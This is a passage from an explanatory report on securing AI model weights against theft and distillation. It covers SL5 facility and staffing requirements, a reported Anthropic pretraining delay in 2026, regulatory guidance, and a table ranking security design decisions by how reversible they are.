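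Current chips do not meet the requirement. The memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on the main processor, and NVIDIA does not promise protection against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

Staffing takes time as well. The draft sorts every job into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the fifth may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Staffing one zone around the clock therefore takes 336 hours of work a week, or nine full-time employees, not counting holiday cover. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and candidates for the top two levels also have interviews. The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

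Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a leading state's agents. The company may need the government's help, possibly under a new law, and it cannot control how long that takes.

Some of the 43 controls in the draft don't need years of preparation. Anthropic already requires two people to approve access to weights, and a company could presumably introduce annual access agreements in a few weeks. The argument for starting now is strong for buildings, chips and vetting, but it doesn't apply to every control.

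The draft also leaves out selling access to a model. An SL5 network has no outside connection, so a provider could not run an API from it. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable models to earn more by automating AI research inside the company than by serving customers. A developer that wanted to do both with the same model would need a second copy on a less protected network, and a thief would target that copy.

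### Reasons to wait, and the replies

A company that builds protection early has to guess what attackers will want. OpenAI opened its first API for language models in 2020, years before it had reasoning traces to hide. A designer could have spent heavily on security that year without protecting these traces, which distillers now value most. Early designs can also fail, as the first scheme for encrypting hidden reasoning did.

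This uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the start-up's early protection has only a 50% chance of fitting the eventual attack, the theft would have to cost more than $18 million, instead of $8 million, to justify building the protection now.

Strict controls also slow research. The SL5 draft bans writing and running code interactively inside a weight enclave, and every program must be tested and digitally signed before it runs there, so a researcher who wants a quick look at one layer of a model has to wait. To limit the delay, the draft allows researchers and AI systems to run experiments with fewer checks in confined environments outside the enclaves. This helps with experiments that don't need the weights, but does little for people who study a model's inner workings.

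*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* accepts that security and speed conflict. In it, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of the security of model weights, proposes that the United States develop the tools for SL5 without necessarily using them yet. Research would continue at full speed, and the government or the companies could deploy the tools once a model became important enough.

As part of this plan, the government would first build small pilot facilities that can run finished models but not train large ones. Engineers could test equipment and train staff there before anyone spent tens of billions of dollars on a full-scale site. A pilot could also house a model in an emergency if its importance became clear only after training. This late protection would be useful, but it would not help if somebody had already copied the model.

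Nevo also wants officials to check whether existing data centres could be converted. The SL5 Task Force says the necessary capabilities cannot be retrofitted at short notice, which leaves open whether conversion is possible over several years. A feasibility study would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

A harder objection to answer is that a start-up that spends heavily on protecting a mediocre model may run out of money before it has anything worth copying. Nevo argues that companies spend too little on security because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and because a company that invests alone falls behind its competitors. That is a good argument for regulating leading developers, but it gives a small firm no reason to guard a model weaker than ones anybody can download.

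Such a firm can still make the choices that cost almost nothing at the start. It can have its model return only text, keep the weights off laptops, give each program its own credential, and store payment card fingerprints instead of the cards' last four digits. If the firm later builds a valuable model, it will have fewer old copies to find and better records to search.

### Anthropic delays a training run

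In November 2026 Anthropic postponed a model to improve protection first. According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company moved pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for AI developers to slow down but said that a complete pause would be neither feasible nor desirable.

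Amodei said the main reasons were to better secure the next model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows its developers' intentions and values. He said no incident had prompted the decision and called a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic can extend the delay to the release if it isn't satisfied by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Anthropic is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal. He adds that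 OpenAI says it has taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

Replacing suppliers' software is a retrofit, and its benefit is uncertain. Replacement removes the risk that someone attacks Anthropic through a supplier, and the SL5 draft recommends custom development for critical components that a company can't otherwise trust. But judging by Google's figures, new code usually has more flaws than old code. Anthropic could reduce that problem by writing the replacements in a safer programming language and keeping them small.

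Critics mostly object that the delay is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group that favours pausing AI research and development. The group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

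A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers on to the next stage of work, as it would have anyway. Another reader replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. A third separately pointed out that Anthropic was also reassigning a significant number of researchers, which is a sacrifice however the computers are being used.

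Investors did not seem worried by the delay. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that delay costs a company little, because rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had also spread over the weekend.

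The forecast of two or three days measures only how much the delay slows AI progress. How much harder the weights will be to steal depends on what Anthropic finishes before January. Six weeks is far too short to construct a shielded building or influence a chip design. It may be long enough to remove old permissions, lower the limits on outgoing data and replace some software, and these changes are more useful if they are made before training produces any weights. Amodei has proposed that outside auditors use simulated attacks to test how well developers protect their weights. Such a test in January would show more about the security of the weights than the length of the delay does.

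### What official guidance asks designers to do

Most official guidance recommends early protection, but little of it is binding. In its 2023 *Secure by Design* principles, CISA asks software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about flaws and put senior managers in charge. Since 2024 companies have also been able to sign a pledge with seven goals. Both are voluntary, and neither deals specifically with copying a model.

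Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with CISA in November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines, which are voluntary. For the design stage, the document recommends that developers train staff about threats, work out how someone might attack the system, and consider security alongside performance when they choose a model. It also recommends protecting the model against people who reach the weights directly and people who try to reconstruct it through queries.

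The European standards body ETSI turned similar advice into a formal standard, EN 304 223, and published version 2.1.1 in December 2025. Its 13 principles range from design to the disposal of old models. One provision requires developers that offer an API to protect the system against attacks through it, for example by limiting the rate of access to hinder reverse engineering. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it, but a company that claims to meet it has to follow its mandatory provisions.

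The EU's AI Act goes further for the most powerful models. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

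The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. The code's measures include a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption of stored weights, narrow interfaces and independent security reviews. Signing is voluntary, but providers that decline must still comply with the Act another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused.

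The code allows providers to delay some protection. They may strengthen their security in stages as a model becomes more capable, and they don't have to apply these measures to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are public. This exemption spares smaller firms from protecting models that nobody would have a reason to steal. However, staging works only for measures that a provider can introduce quickly, so providers still have to order chips and plan buildings before they reach the stage that needs them.

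American guidance for AI data centres is still developing. NIST's draft SP 800-239 was open for comments until 25 September 2026. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the final version could enter government procurement terms and other contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. It would then bind many suppliers without a new law. The agenda for a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for data centre security.

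During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that let them resume after a fault. A thief could steal the model by copying one of these files. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis, finds that existing standards don't adequately cover who may access them. A 90-day run that saves a checkpoint every six hours produces 360. If the developer sets access rules on the first day, they cover every checkpoint, but a developer that waits until the last day has to trace where all the existing files went.

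### Design decisions by how reversible they are

The first decisions in the table are the hardest to reverse, and a provider should settle them before the event listed in the last column. The provider can safely leave the last few decisions until it knows more about its customers and attackers.

| Design decision | What a late change can do | What it cannot recover | Decide before |
|---|---|---|---|
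| Giving customers or partners readable weights | Protect the next model | Copies already delivered | The first delivery |
| Security features in AI chips | Protect models moved to a later generation of chips | Years of design time; chips already bought | The chip's architecture is fixed |
| Site, walls and shielding of a data centre | Convert part of the site, slowly and at high cost | Construction time; anything stolen meanwhile | Construction |
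| Who learns the training methods | Restrict new discoveries | What employees already know | The research begins |
| Who can copy weights and checkpoints | Restrict new copies and search for old ones | Copies that have left the company | Training begins |
| Showing full reasoning traces | Hide new traces | Traces that distillers have collected | The model's release |
| Watermarking answers | Mark new answers | The chance to trace copies trained on unmarked ones | The model's release |
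| Which account details to log | Improve later records | Evidence of earlier campaigns | The service opens |
| Identity checks for ordinary accounts | Check existing customers, some of whom will leave | Answers already sent to unverified accounts | The service opens |
| Returning log-probabilities | Withdraw them, which breaks some customers' software | Numbers already collected, most of little use | Customers build on them |
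| Quotas, request classifiers and alarm thresholds | Change them within hours or days | Answers sent before the change | No fixed point; adjust as attacks change |
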